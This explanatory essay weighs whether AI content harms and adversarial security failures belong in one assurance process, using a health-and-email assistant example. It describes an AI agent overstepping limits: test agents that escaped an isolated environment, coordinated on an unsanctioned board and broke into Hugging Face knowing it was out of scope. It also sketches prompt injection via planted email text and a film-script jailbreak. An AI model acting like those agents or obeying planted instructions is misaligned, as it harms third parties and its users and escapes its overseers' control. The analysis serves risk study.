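# Should content harms and adversarial security failures share one assurance process for AI?

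## What an assurance process is and which two kinds of failure are in question

Assurance is the work of producing evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated property of a system. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and medical devices, and AI developers, regulators and outside testers now do it for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Much of this work concerns two kinds of failure. In the first, a model produces harmful output in ordinary use, such as bad medical advice. In the second, somebody attacks the system and makes it do something it should not. Many organisations handle both in one programme, often called "AI safety", although researchers disagree about how much that term covers. Combining the two might catch failures that separate specialists would miss, but it might also confuse two questions that need different answers, so it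 is not obvious that organisations should do it.

Suppose an AI assistant answers health questions and can also read and send its user's email. A parent asks how much liquid painkiller to give a child, and the assistant gives a dose that is too high. This is a content harm, which means harm that comes from what an AI system says or generates, whether or not anyone attacked it.

On another day, a stranger sends the user a message with an instruction for any AI reading it to forward the last month's mail to an outside address, and the assistant forwards it. That is an adversarial security failure, in which somebody deliberately exploits a weakness to make a system break a property it should keep, in this case the privacy of the user's mail.

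In a third case, the user manipulates the assistant. The operator has forbidden it to explain how to forge a prescription, but the user gets the explanation by presenting the request as dialogue for a film script. People who agree on how to classify the wrong dose and the stolen mail disagree about this case.

### Assurance, the assurance case and the assurance process

The US standards agency NIST keeps a glossary of terms from government publications, and its definitions of assurance differ. Several define it only in terms of security, as the grounds for confidence that a system's security controls work. A broader one, adapted from an international standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim, and a note adds that claims may concern safety or security and may be interrelated. NIST's *System Assurance* entry combines both in a single definition, as confidence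 that the system functions as intended and has no exploitable vulnerabilities. The broad definition is useful here because it starts with the claim and leaves open whether safety and security claims belong together.

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. NIST's *assurance case* entry specifies a top-level claim, systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, in a form that someone else can audit. AI developers more often call it a "safety case". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers or regulators can base decisions on one, such as whether to deploy a system.

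For the wrong dose, the claim might be that the assistant almost never gives a dose above the label's maximum when parents ask about common children's medicines. The evidence could be several thousand answers graded by pharmacists. The argument would have to connect those answers to the ones real parents will get, and it would rely on the assumption that real questions resemble the test questions.

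For the stolen mail, the claim might be that no text in an incoming message can make the assistant send anything without the user's approval. Handling several thousand ordinary messages correctly would be almost no evidence for that. The developer would need people to try to break the claim, and probably a design feature too, such as code outside the model that holds every outgoing message until the user confirms it. The argument would also include an assumption about the attacker, for example that the attacker can send email but does not control the user's phone. Both arguments have the form of an assurance case, and that form allows a developer to put the two claims in one document or in separate ones.

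An assurance process is the sequence of analysis, testing, acceptance, monitoring and repair that produces the assurance and keeps it current. In the dosing example, somebody first works out how doses go wrong (millilitres are confused with milligrams, or a child's age with the child's weight). Somebody then tests for those errors, and somebody decides that the error rate is low enough for release. After release, staff sample conversations, read complaints, correct what they find and test again.

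Those later stages need stating because one of the main standards does not cover them. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) sets out vocabulary for claims, arguments and evidence across a product's lifecycle, from concept to retirement. It excludes assurance for a service in ongoing operation, such as the health and email assistant. The operator can change the assistant's model or filters at any time, and an assurance case from the week before may then no longer describe the system in use.

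### Hazards, vulnerabilities and attacks

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as wrong dosing advice or the disclosure of private mail, whatever triggers it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models withstand manipulation, separates the hazard from the attack. The hazard is the kind of harm, such as self-harm or a privacy violation, and the attack is the mechanism someone uses to bring it about, such as role-play or an encoded request. The two vary independently, since a tester can use one mechanism for every hazard or many mechanisms for one hazard. The paper uses "risk" to mean the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with its severity.

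A vulnerability is a weakness that, unlike a hazard, does damage only when an attacker exploits it. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, describe a security problem as a combination of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. In the mail theft, the asset is the correspondence, the adversary is the stranger, and the vulnerability is in how language models take in text. NIST (2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker can write instructions where the application expects data. The agency compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command.

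A threat model describes who might attack, and with what access, means and aims. NIST distinguishes four capabilities an attacker may have: control of some training data, control of the model's parameters, the ability to send queries, and control of a resource the model will read. The stranger in the email case needs only control of a resource the model will read, and the user with the film script needs only the ability to send queries.

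A threat model also determines what a test result can be evidence for. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who submits one text prompt, sees one response and has no access to the model's internals, and they exclude systems that use tools. These limits are reasonable for their purpose, but they mean that a perfect score for the health and email assistant would provide no evidence about the mail theft, which depends on the assistant's ability to read and send mail.

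Developers usually protect against forbidden output with guardrails, which are training, filters or rules that should stop the system from producing certain outputs or taking certain actions. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce output its guardrails should prevent. Prompt injection, in the sense that fits the stolen mail, occurs when an AI system reads material containing planted instructions and follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. NIST calls this the indirect form and uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to include some instructions typed by the user.

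Indirect injection and jailbreaks differ in who attacks and who is harmed. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party, and NIST observes that the primary user is often the one harmed. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and any harm may fall on somebody outside the conversation. NIST puts the jailbreaker's goal in its own category, "misuse enablement", alongside the older goals of disrupting a system, corrupting its behaviour and taking private information.

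The remaining case is the forged prescription. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute over similar cases. Critics of jailbreak research argue that jailbreaks pose little practical danger, pointing to jailbroken models that give naive and impractical answers about building a bomb. From a security perspective, the guardrail is itself a property that the system should keep, so an attack that breaks it is a failure however feeble the resulting text. Judged by what the forger can now do, the forged prescription may be a minor content harm or none, but from the security perspective it is still a failure because the control did not hold.

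### Six things that "one process" can mean

A proposal to put content harms and adversarial security failures through "one process" can mean at least six different things.

| What the two kinds of work would share | What that would look like for the health and email assistant |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Everyone uses "hazard", "risk" and "severity" in the same sense |
| Risk register | One list holds dosing errors and mail theft, with a priority, an owner and a plan for each |
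| Analysis and tests | One team studies both failures by the same method and runs one set of tests |
| Acceptance criterion | One threshold decides whether the assistant is fit for release |
| Reporting channel | A parent who received a wrong dose and a researcher with a working attack report to the same queue |
| Person who signs off | One named person accepts the remaining risk from both |

Answering yes to one of these questions does not require answering yes to the others. A company can keep a single risk register and still divide the work, because the register lists an owner for each risk, and the owner of dosing errors need not be the owner of mail theft. It can also use the same tests for both kinds of failure and keep the results separate. Maple and colleagues send the same underlying prompts to a model twice, once plainly and once in the form of an attack, and grade both sets of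 responses by the same standard, but they treat safety on plain prompts and robustness under attack as "related but separate system properties". A company could adopt that whole procedure and still set a separate release threshold for each property.

*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) proposes another mixture of shared and separate work, for safety-critical systems in general. It restates a set of software safety assurance principles for security. For example, the requirements must address the software's contribution to vulnerabilities, and must keep their intent as engineers break them down into smaller ones. Safety and security then share some vocabulary and structure their arguments in the same way, but each keeps its own analysis and specialists. The two teams exchange risk information at fixed synchronisation points.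 Johnson and Kelly call this independent co-assurance.

Some of the six are harder to share than others. A single acceptance threshold needs a scale that can measure both a wrong dose and a stolen mailbox, and Johnson and Kelly found no widely accepted definition of risk that covers both safety and security. A single signature raises a question of competence, because they think a practitioner from one domain is unlikely to have the oversight and authority to judge effects in the other alone. They also warn of overconfidence in anyone who tries. A company could still ask a specialist in each domain for a judgement and have one executive make the final decision based on both analyses.

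### The argument for one process

The case for joining the work and the case for keeping it separate each have four premises. The two sets do not contradict each other point by point, and a reader could accept all eight and still have to decide which of the six kinds of sharing those premises support. Qi and colleagues' position can be used to support both cases, because they want risk management to include both safety and security, with each stated explicitly.

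- Attacks and accidents can cause the same harm. A gap in the training data can lead the assistant to double a child's dose, and so can an instruction that somebody planted on a web page it consulted. The child is equally ill. Qi and colleagues trace such cases as a causal chain that starts with a security failure and ends in the kind of harm that safety work exists to prevent, so that security is often a precondition of safety. Lin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car and crashes it.

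- A fix for one affects the other. Lin and colleagues warn that a patch for a safety flaw may open a new vulnerability, and that aggressive training against attacks may make a model less accurate or less fair on harmless inputs. Maple and colleagues raise a related possibility: a developer may train a system to recognise the style of a jailbreak, and the system may then refuse harmless requests written in that style. If the email assistant learns to disregard anything in a message that resembles an instruction, it may also disregard a pharmacist's note correcting a dose.

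- The same tests can serve both. A prompt about self-harm, sent plainly, shows how the model treats an ordinary user. Reworked as role-play, it shows whether the guardrail holds under pressure. Because the underlying request and the grading standard stay constant, a tester can attribute a change in the rate of harmful responses to the attack. Two teams with separate prompts and separate graders would lose that comparison.

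- Separate processes leave gaps. Suppose that the dosing team assumes honest inputs and the security team guards the mailbox. Neither is then looking for a planted instruction that changes a dose. Johnson and Kelly argue that work in silos also hides conflicts between safety and security until late in development, when changes cost more, and that a safety argument deserves little confidence if its authors have not considered security.

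The conclusion is that the people who look for one failure should look for the other as part of the same process.

### The argument for two processes

The opposite case also has four premises, and concludes that each failure needs a process of its own.

- The failures differ in kind. Lin and colleagues put the difference in intent, and illustrate it with a message from Alice to Bob. If the danger is noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short value computed from the message, and Bob can recompute it to see whether anything has changed. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. Against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that Eve does not have. The damage to the message may be identical in the two cases, and the protection against noise still fails against Eve.

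- Their risks are measured differently. Safety engineers commonly describe a risk by its severity and likelihood. Johnson and Kelly note that security engineers bring in further factors, among them the attacker's motivation, and find likelihood harder to estimate. Qi and colleagues give the reason in an example: an accident may trigger a certain failure once in a million uses, while an attacker who controls the route to it can trigger the failure every time. They therefore associate safety work with probabilities and security work with the worst case.

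- They are repaired differently. A developer can reduce dosing errors by improving the training data, or by having the assistant look doses up in a reference work. A better-trained model might also resist more planted instructions, but NIST describes another approach, which is to design the system on the assumption that the model will misbehave once malicious people can reach it. The repair for the stolen mail would then leave the model alone and limit its permission to send. No such limit would correct a wrong dose, because the advice does its harm when the parent reads it.

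- In a merged process one crowds out the other. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. They also cite medical devices. US manufacturers already had to manage risk under the general quality rules, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make sure that they considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. The neglect can run the other way too. A team intent on stopping determined attackers may dismiss a cheap filter because an attacker can get round it, even if the filter would have prevented a good many accidents.

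## Where harmful output ends and a security failure begins

The argument for two processes assumes that content harms and adversarial security failures differ in kind. If they do, some test should place any given failure in one category or the other. Researchers have proposed several tests, which sometimes classify the same failure differently. One considers whether anybody meant to cause the failure, another whom or what it damages, and another which protection failed. The choice of test makes no difference for the wrong painkiller dose, but for a jailbreak it can determine which team handles the problem, or whether anyone considers it a problem.

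Most of this literature uses the terms "safety" and "security". Content harms fall under safety, which also covers damage an AI agent can do through its actions.

### Intent, direction of harm and the broken property

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define security as resilience against intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate why the distinction matters with a message from Alice to Bob. A checksum is enough if Alice only has to guard against noise, but she needs an authentication code if Eve might tamper with the message.

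They sort chatbot failures in the same way. If a model gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, and a user relies on it, that is a safety failure. If an attacker gets past the model's filters to obtain malicious code, that is a security failure. They also put the deliberate use of a chatbot to produce disinformation under security, which fits their own definition less well. Suppose a swindler asks the health and email assistant, in plain words, for a friendly letter about an investment, and the assistant writes it. The swindler means harm but has used the assistant as any user would, without attacking its data, algorithms or operations.

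Qi and colleagues distinguish safety work, which protects the outside world from the system, from security work, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. They treat the presence of an attacker as a separate dimension, the threat model. Security work has mostly assumed an attacker and safety work mostly has not, but they note that safety researchers increasingly do.

Separating the direction of harm from the presence of an attacker gives four combinations. The assistant may double a dose because of a gap in its training data, which harms people outside the system without any attacker. It may also double the dose because an attacker planted an instruction, which causes the same outward harm. A thief may copy the model's parameters, which is an attack on the system itself. Finally, the assistant may accidentally attach the wrong file to an email and disclose private correspondence,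 so that the system loses confidentiality, a classic security property, without an attacker. The intent criterion makes this last case a safety failure, though a security officer would probably still want to know about it.

Institutions have built on these distinctions. Qi and colleagues cite nuclear energy, where negotiators dealt with accidents and malicious actors separately, and law and information-sharing then developed separately too. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more recently suggested that the two communities work together more. In AI, the US National Science Foundation excluded research on securing systems against adversaries from its programme on safe learning-enabled systems, while the defence research agency DARPA funded such research through a separate programme. Academics disagree about which field contains the other. Some place security problems under AI safety,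 while at least one security writer treats AI safety as part of AI security.

A developer can also ignore motive and victim and look only at which property failed. Qi and colleagues describe this as the security perspective on jailbreaks. They add that attacks and defences around a guardrail form a self-contained game, which researchers can study before later models become capable of more serious harm. Models have become much more capable since they wrote that in 2024.

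*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) makes the property criterion more exact. It defines the set of all objectives that an agent is ever permitted to pursue. A prompt whose objective lies outside that set is a jailbreak, such as a request for instructions for making a bioweapon, which no context makes acceptable. A prompt whose objective lies inside the set but conflicts with higher-priority instructions, such as the operator's, is a direct prompt injection. For example, an agent might properly reveal a company's pricing algorithm to an internal auditor, but a customer who tricks it into doing so has overridden higher-priority instructions. In both cases the attacker is the logged-in user. The distinction matters for assurance because an agent that resists every jailbreak may still be open to direct injection, so each property needs its own evidence.

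The forged prescription shows how fine this distinction is. The operator has forbidden the explanation, but a course that teaches pharmacists to spot forgeries might well allow it. Under the framework, the film-script trick would therefore be a direct injection, although most people would call it a jailbreak. It is also unclear who decides what belongs in **O**. The framework describes **O** as the ideal set of allowed objectives but also uses the model's safety training to define its boundary, and the two differ whenever the training is incomplete. If the developer forgot to train the model against some dangerous request, the request lies outside the ideal set but inside the trained one, and it is unclear whether a user who makes it has violated anything.

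### When "safety" covers malicious use

Public bodies often use "safety" to cover both harmful output and security failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes malicious use as the intentional use of AI to cause harm, and malfunctions as systems failing or operating outside their intended parameters. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, while malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. The 2026 edition kept malicious use but dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered.

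This scheme still divides harms by intent, but now does so within safety. The swindler's letter clearly counts as malicious use, whether or not the swindler had to trick the model. The theft of mail through the assistant is harder to classify, because the AI belongs to the victim. Lin and colleagues found that the 2025 edition defines security separately, as resilience to "technical interference" such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. Jailbreaks are hard to place under these definitions because they interfere with a system through ordinary conversation and are often a step towards malicious use.

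Lin and colleagues accept that the broad usage of "AI safety" can suit public debate and high-level policy, but Qi and colleagues describe how it can go wrong. Academics may call for "AI safety" rules, assuming these include security, while policymakers from fields that separate the two may write rules that cover only accidents. Both groups would believe they had agreed, but the rules would not cover attacks.

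Another complaint is that "safety" has come to mean too much. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrow an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that concepts of harm such as bullying and trauma tend to expand over time. They expand horizontally when people apply them to new kinds of thing and vertically when people apply them to milder cases. Fearnley and Habli's baseline is the definition common in safety engineering: freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that AI safety has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically to include emotional wellbeing.

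Their baseline does not mention who or what causes the harm, so a child who receives a double dose has come to harm in the engineering sense whether or not a stranger planted the instruction. The engineering meaning of "safety" therefore already includes some attacks. It has to be stretched to include much of what AI developers test for as safety, such as offensive language, which would rarely have counted as a safety matter in a factory or an aircraft.

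Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good or bad overall. They think it pushes developers to look at more ways a system can hurt people, and to spell out in a safety case which harms they mean. But a discipline that takes on nearly every value may stop being distinct. They quote the technology journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also being responsible for discrimination and for retaining laid-off workers. They also cite a worry that lumping safety together with other good properties makes it harder to tell which benchmarks measure safety, and lets a company present a general improvement in its model as a safety advance.

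In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established engineering terms with vaguer ones that lower the standard. They define safety as preventing a system from affecting its environment in an undesirable or hazardous way. They object to counting broad misuse as a hazard because, in safety engineering, a hazard belongs to a particular system in a particular setting, and engineers can compare its risk with a threshold that society has accepted for that setting. The chance that someone will misuse a general model isn't tied to a particular setting, so it has no such threshold. They point out that people have misused software and nuclear technology before, and nobody called that a failure mode of the equipment.

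This seems right about the swindler's letter, and it makes an assurance case for the letter hard to write. For the dosing error, the operator can say who asks, about which medicines, and how often a wrong answer would be tolerable, but the harm from the letter depends on what swindlers do with it and what they could have written without help. In the same April 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West also dismissed as speculative the concern that models might act autonomously and do harm, but OpenAI's agents did so fifteen months later.

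### Five hard cases

The table below applies the three criteria to five cases. "Safety" and "security" have the meanings that each criterion gives them.

| Case | Intent | Direction of harm | Property broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong medical answer | Safety | Safety | Safety, since no protection gave way |
| Prompt injection through a third party's document | Security | Security first, then harm to the user | Security |
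| Microsoft's chatbot Tay (2016) | Depends on which users one means | Safety | Security |
| A jailbreak in the user's own session | Security if the user is malicious, otherwise unclear | Safety, or no failure if the output is useless | Security |
| The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (2026) | Safety, unless the agents count as adversaries | Safety for OpenAI, security for Hugging Face | Security |

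The wrong medical answer is the clearest kind of case, but even here the property criterion needs care. If the operator has promised that no dose will exceed the label's maximum and has installed a filter to enforce this, an ordinary question that gets past the filter also breaks a protection, even though nobody attacked it. Whether that counts as a security failure depends on whether the operator listed the filter among its security properties, which is an odd basis for classifying a failure.

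For the injected document, all three criteria point to security, but the direction of harm depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the whole assistant, including the mailbox, the stranger has attacked it and taken something from it. If the system is only the language model, the mail is outside it, and the model has harmed its surroundings by sending the mail away. The table follows Qi and colleagues' causal chain from harm done to the system to harm done by it.

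Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist and other offensive messages. Qi and colleagues cite it as an example of the grey area between accident and attack, where casual users supply hostile input out of curiosity or for fun. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, instead blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Probably both kinds of user were present. If so, some of the posts fall under safety and others under security when classified by intent, although Microsoft would have needed the same fix for all of them. Classified by the direction of harm, they all fall under safety, because they offended people outside the system. This requires the expanded sense of safety that Fearnley and Habli describe, since offensive posts would not meet their baseline of harm to health, property or the environment.

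The criteria conflict most over jailbreaks. A forger, a screenwriter and a bored teenager can all use the same film-script request to get an explanation of how to forge a prescription. Only the forger has malicious intent. As for the direction of harm, the assistant is unharmed, and harm reaches the outside world only if somebody forges a prescription and a pharmacist accepts it. On the property criterion, the control has failed in all three sessions, and the operator can establish this from the conversation alone. The conflict also affects where a person who finds a jailbreak should report it.

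The break-in at Hugging Face is harder still to classify, because there was no outside attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging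 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

This is a safety failure under Lin and colleagues' definitions, because they count misaligned objectives under safety and their adversaries are hackers, criminals, states and malicious insiders. But METR also found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was out of scope for their tasks. People would call that deliberate if a contractor did it. OpenAI's technical report describes the models' actions as "unintended", which is true of OpenAI's own intentions but leaves open how to describe what the agents were doing. A commentary from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends that companies include their own AI systems in their threat models, as adversaries with the capabilities of an insider. A company can do this without deciding whether an agent has intentions.

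Classifying the incident by direction of harm gives a different answer for each company. For OpenAI, a system it was running damaged somebody else. For Hugging Face, an intruder came in from outside, and the fact that the intruder was somebody's test subject would make little difference to the company's defences. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so in this respect the system was both the attacker and part of what it attacked. *For Policy’s Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works in AI governance, has a similar problem. It defines security as protecting AI from malicious humans, but its list of security problems includes agents that copy themselves out of the environment meant to hold them, which can happen without a malicious human.

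OpenAI treated the event as both a security problem and an alignment problem. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The company's technical report has one chapter on lessons for security and another on lessons for alignment, the work of getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend.

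The events before the break-in suggest how seeing only one side of a problem can lead to harm. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board, along with some forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Staff responded much as they might have to any intrusion. They opened a security incident, closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. According to OpenAI, the people leading that response did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. This is one company's account of its own failure, and it does not establish that the label "security" caused the oversight. A better handover between two separate teams might have been enough to prevent it. Still, a planned exchange of information between the people who study model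 behaviour and the people who defend the network would have had something important to cover.

The premise that the two failures differ in kind is only partly right. Protection against accidents does differ from protection against opponents, as Alice's two codes show, and a team that knows only one of them will leave gaps. But many actual failures do not belong to just one kind. A developer can use the three criteria to record separate facts about a failure, namely who or what caused it, whom it hurt, and which control failed. For the forged prescription, the developer would record that a user of unknown motive disguised the request, that nobody outside has yet been harmed, and that the rule against forgery advice failed. That entry is more useful than a label, and it helps the operator see which specialists to call.

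### The curious user

Industrial engineers encountered people who break rules without meaning harm long before chatbots existed. For example, a worker might tape down the switch on a machine's safety gate to clear jams faster. The worker has defeated a protection on purpose but doesn't want anyone to get hurt.

*Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers how to apply the IEC's functional safety and security standards together in industrial control. It has one clause headed "Reasonably foreseeable misuse (safety)" and another on preventing "malevolent and unauthorized actions (security)". Reasonably foreseeable misuse generally means use that the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour, such as taping a switch to disable it. Breaking into the control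 network to disable the same switch belongs under the security clause.

A curious user of the health and email assistant has read online that the film-script trick works and wants to see it happen. This user is not malevolent, but the action is unauthorised because the operator has forbidden the output. It is also foreseeable, since an operator with many users can be nearly certain that some will try a published trick. The curious user fits both headings because "intent" can mean intent to get round the control or intent to hurt somebody. The curious user has only the first, while the forger has both. The worker with the tape is in the same position as the curious user, and safety engineers have not usually treated that worker as an enemy.

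There is a good argument for putting the curious user on the safety side when the operator designs the assistant, because designers have to plan for foreseeable misuse, just as they plan for rain or a dropped phone. An operator that classes every such user as an attacker may be tempted to blame the user when a published trick works, and to respond with bans. Microsoft, for example, could have expected people on Twitter to try to make its chatbot Tay say terrible things, whatever share of them were organised.

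Curious users also behave more like an ordinary hazard than a determined forger does. Most of them will copy a known trick and give up if it fails, so an operator can estimate how often they will try and which tricks they will use. A determined forger will keep changing the request until something works. Last month's conversations are of little help in predicting the forger's next attempt, which is why security specialists prefer to reason about the worst case. A simple filter that recognises published jailbreaks may therefore protect well against curious users but badly against forgers, and the operator should claim only that it protects against curious users.

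The curious user's success can still lead to harm, because the same trick will work for the forger. It has also shown the operator a weakness without any effort on the operator's part. Both are reasons to pass the finding to the security team, even if the safety team is responsible for dealing with the user.

### Whether intent is visible in an input

All the arguments that rely on intent face a practical objection, which is that an AI system receives the text of a request but not the motive behind it. "How much of this painkiller would be dangerous for a child of twenty kilos?" may come from a parent whose child has just swallowed some, or from somebody who wants to hurt the child. The film-script request may come from a forger or from a tester hired by the operator. If the words are identical, neither a filter nor a person who grades the answers afterwards can sort the requests by intent.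 On this view, a boundary that depends on something nobody can observe is useless for assurance, and developers should handle all the inputs together.

Intent belongs in the threat model, which is set before any input arrives. Bob cannot tell from a garbled message whether noise or Eve is to blame, and he does not need to. Alice decided beforehand that somebody like Eve might be on the line, so she chose an authentication code, which will expose Eve's changes and nearly all accidental ones. Similarly, an operator does not have to guess the motive behind each message to the assistant. It has to decide which kinds of people and accidents the assistant must withstand, and then produce evidence for each of those assumptions.

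Qi and colleagues recommend evaluating each of the usual protections for language models twice, once assuming that nobody is attacking and once assuming that somebody is. Training on human feedback clearly reduces accidental harm, as do filters on input and output, but attackers easily get round both. Critics sometimes dismiss the protections altogether for that reason. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work on image recognition by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who found that a defence against deliberate attacks could still make a system much more robust to ordinary image corruption after attackers had learned to bypass it. The defence had failed as a security measure but was still worth having for safety, and a single verdict of "broken" would have obscured that benefit.

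The reply works for design and testing. It is less convincing when something goes wrong with an assistant already in use, because someone must then decide how to respond to a particular event, often without knowing who caused it. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it could already tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, and its co-founder Clement Delangue later said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the break-in until July 20. An incident team that had to determine intent before classifying the event would have spent those days waiting, even though the intruder's access to the servers was reason enough to act.

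## Measuring average harm and worst-case attack

One premise of the argument for two processes is that the two kinds of failure need different measures of risk. The operator of the health and email assistant, for example, wants to know how often wrong doses occur and whether anyone can steal the mail at all. A company can use a single acceptance threshold only if this premise is false or if it can convert one measure into the other.

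### The two objectives

The measure that suits the wrong dose is expected loss:

R = Σ p(x) · L(x)

Here x is one input, such as a parent's question, and p(x) is the share of ordinary inputs that are exactly x. L(x), the loss, is the average harm done by the system's responses to x, on a scale the operator chooses. It is an average because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The sign Σ means that the products are added up over all possible inputs. If the operator scores every harmful answer as 1 and every other answer as 0, R is the harm rate.

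The measure that suits the stolen mail is the largest loss an attacker can force:

W = max L(x), for x in A

A is the set of inputs that the attacker can produce under the threat model, and "max" is the largest loss among them. The formula leaves out the share p(x) because an input's rarity in ordinary use doesn't matter if somebody can send it on purpose. An input can also be a whole series of messages, so an attacker with time for more attempts has a larger A, and W either grows or stays the same.

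Qi and colleagues describe training a model to refuse forbidden requests as ordinary risk minimisation, which lowers the average loss over a fixed collection of examples. They describe security as a minimax game, in which the developer tries to minimise the maximum loss an adversary can cause.

A repair can greatly reduce R without changing W. Suppose 100 phrasings of a planted instruction each get the assistant to forward mail, and all 100 are equally common on the web. A filter that recognises 99 of them prevents 99% of the expected loss from this source, but W is unchanged because an attacker can use the remaining phrasing. However, W doesn't measure how long the attacker needs to find that phrasing, which the operator would also like to know.

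### What a count of failures can establish

Suppose a popular assistant does harm in one conversation in a million. If it handles 100 million conversations a day, it does harm in about 100 of them. A small operator using the same model for 10,000 conversations a day would see about one harm every 100 days. Whether either rate is tolerable depends on the type of harm, since 100 overdoses are much worse than 100 rude remarks.

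Testers can't easily confirm a rate that low. Suppose they draw 3,000 inputs at random from ordinary use and find no failures. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that still allows for nearly 100,000 harms a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure.

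The bound holds only for inputs that resemble the sample. If one odd string of words always makes the assistant forward the user's mail, 3,000 ordinary messages will almost certainly not contain it.

Repeated attempts favour the attacker. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. If a tester reports "99% resistance", a patient person with a script could probably still break the system in an afternoon. The operator can change these odds without changing the model. Locking an account after ten attempts reduces the chance for that account to just under 10%, although an attacker with 30 accounts can still make 300 attempts.

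Merging results from ordinary prompts and attacks into one failure rate loses information the operator needs. Suppose testers give two systems the same 1,000 prompts, half ordinary and half attacks, and each system fails on 50. The first fails only on ordinary prompts and the second only on attacks. Both have a failure rate of 5%, but the first needs better medical data and the second needs better protection from hostile input.

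The merged score also depends on the mix of prompts. If the test had 900 ordinary prompts and 100 attacks, and the failure rates within each group stayed the same, the first system would fail on 90 prompts and the second on 10. The second system would now look nine times better.

### A rate in practice: chatbots' answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. A smaller share, 5.9%, could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or trying to vote on the wrong day.

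Both figures estimate R, but with different versions of L. The higher figure counts every wrong fact as a loss, while the lower one counts only errors that might cause somebody to lose their vote, which is closer to what most people mean by harm.

The researchers also had to choose p, the mixture of questions. They took common questions verbatim from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which is much better than making questions up. Still, people may ask a chatbot longer or more personal questions than they type into a search box, and the error rate for those could be higher or lower.

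Other tests of election answers got quite different results. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers. The studies used different questions, sets of chatbots and definitions of failure, so their results don't contradict each other. An assurance case that cites a harm rate has to state all three.

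An average can also hide large differences between products and between languages. Gardner reported that one in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The products refused, returned an error or gave no answer on 32% of the voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English. If an operator weights its average by the number of users, a serious problem for a small group will barely change that average.

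The tested system also has to be the one people use. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found similar results through the web interface.

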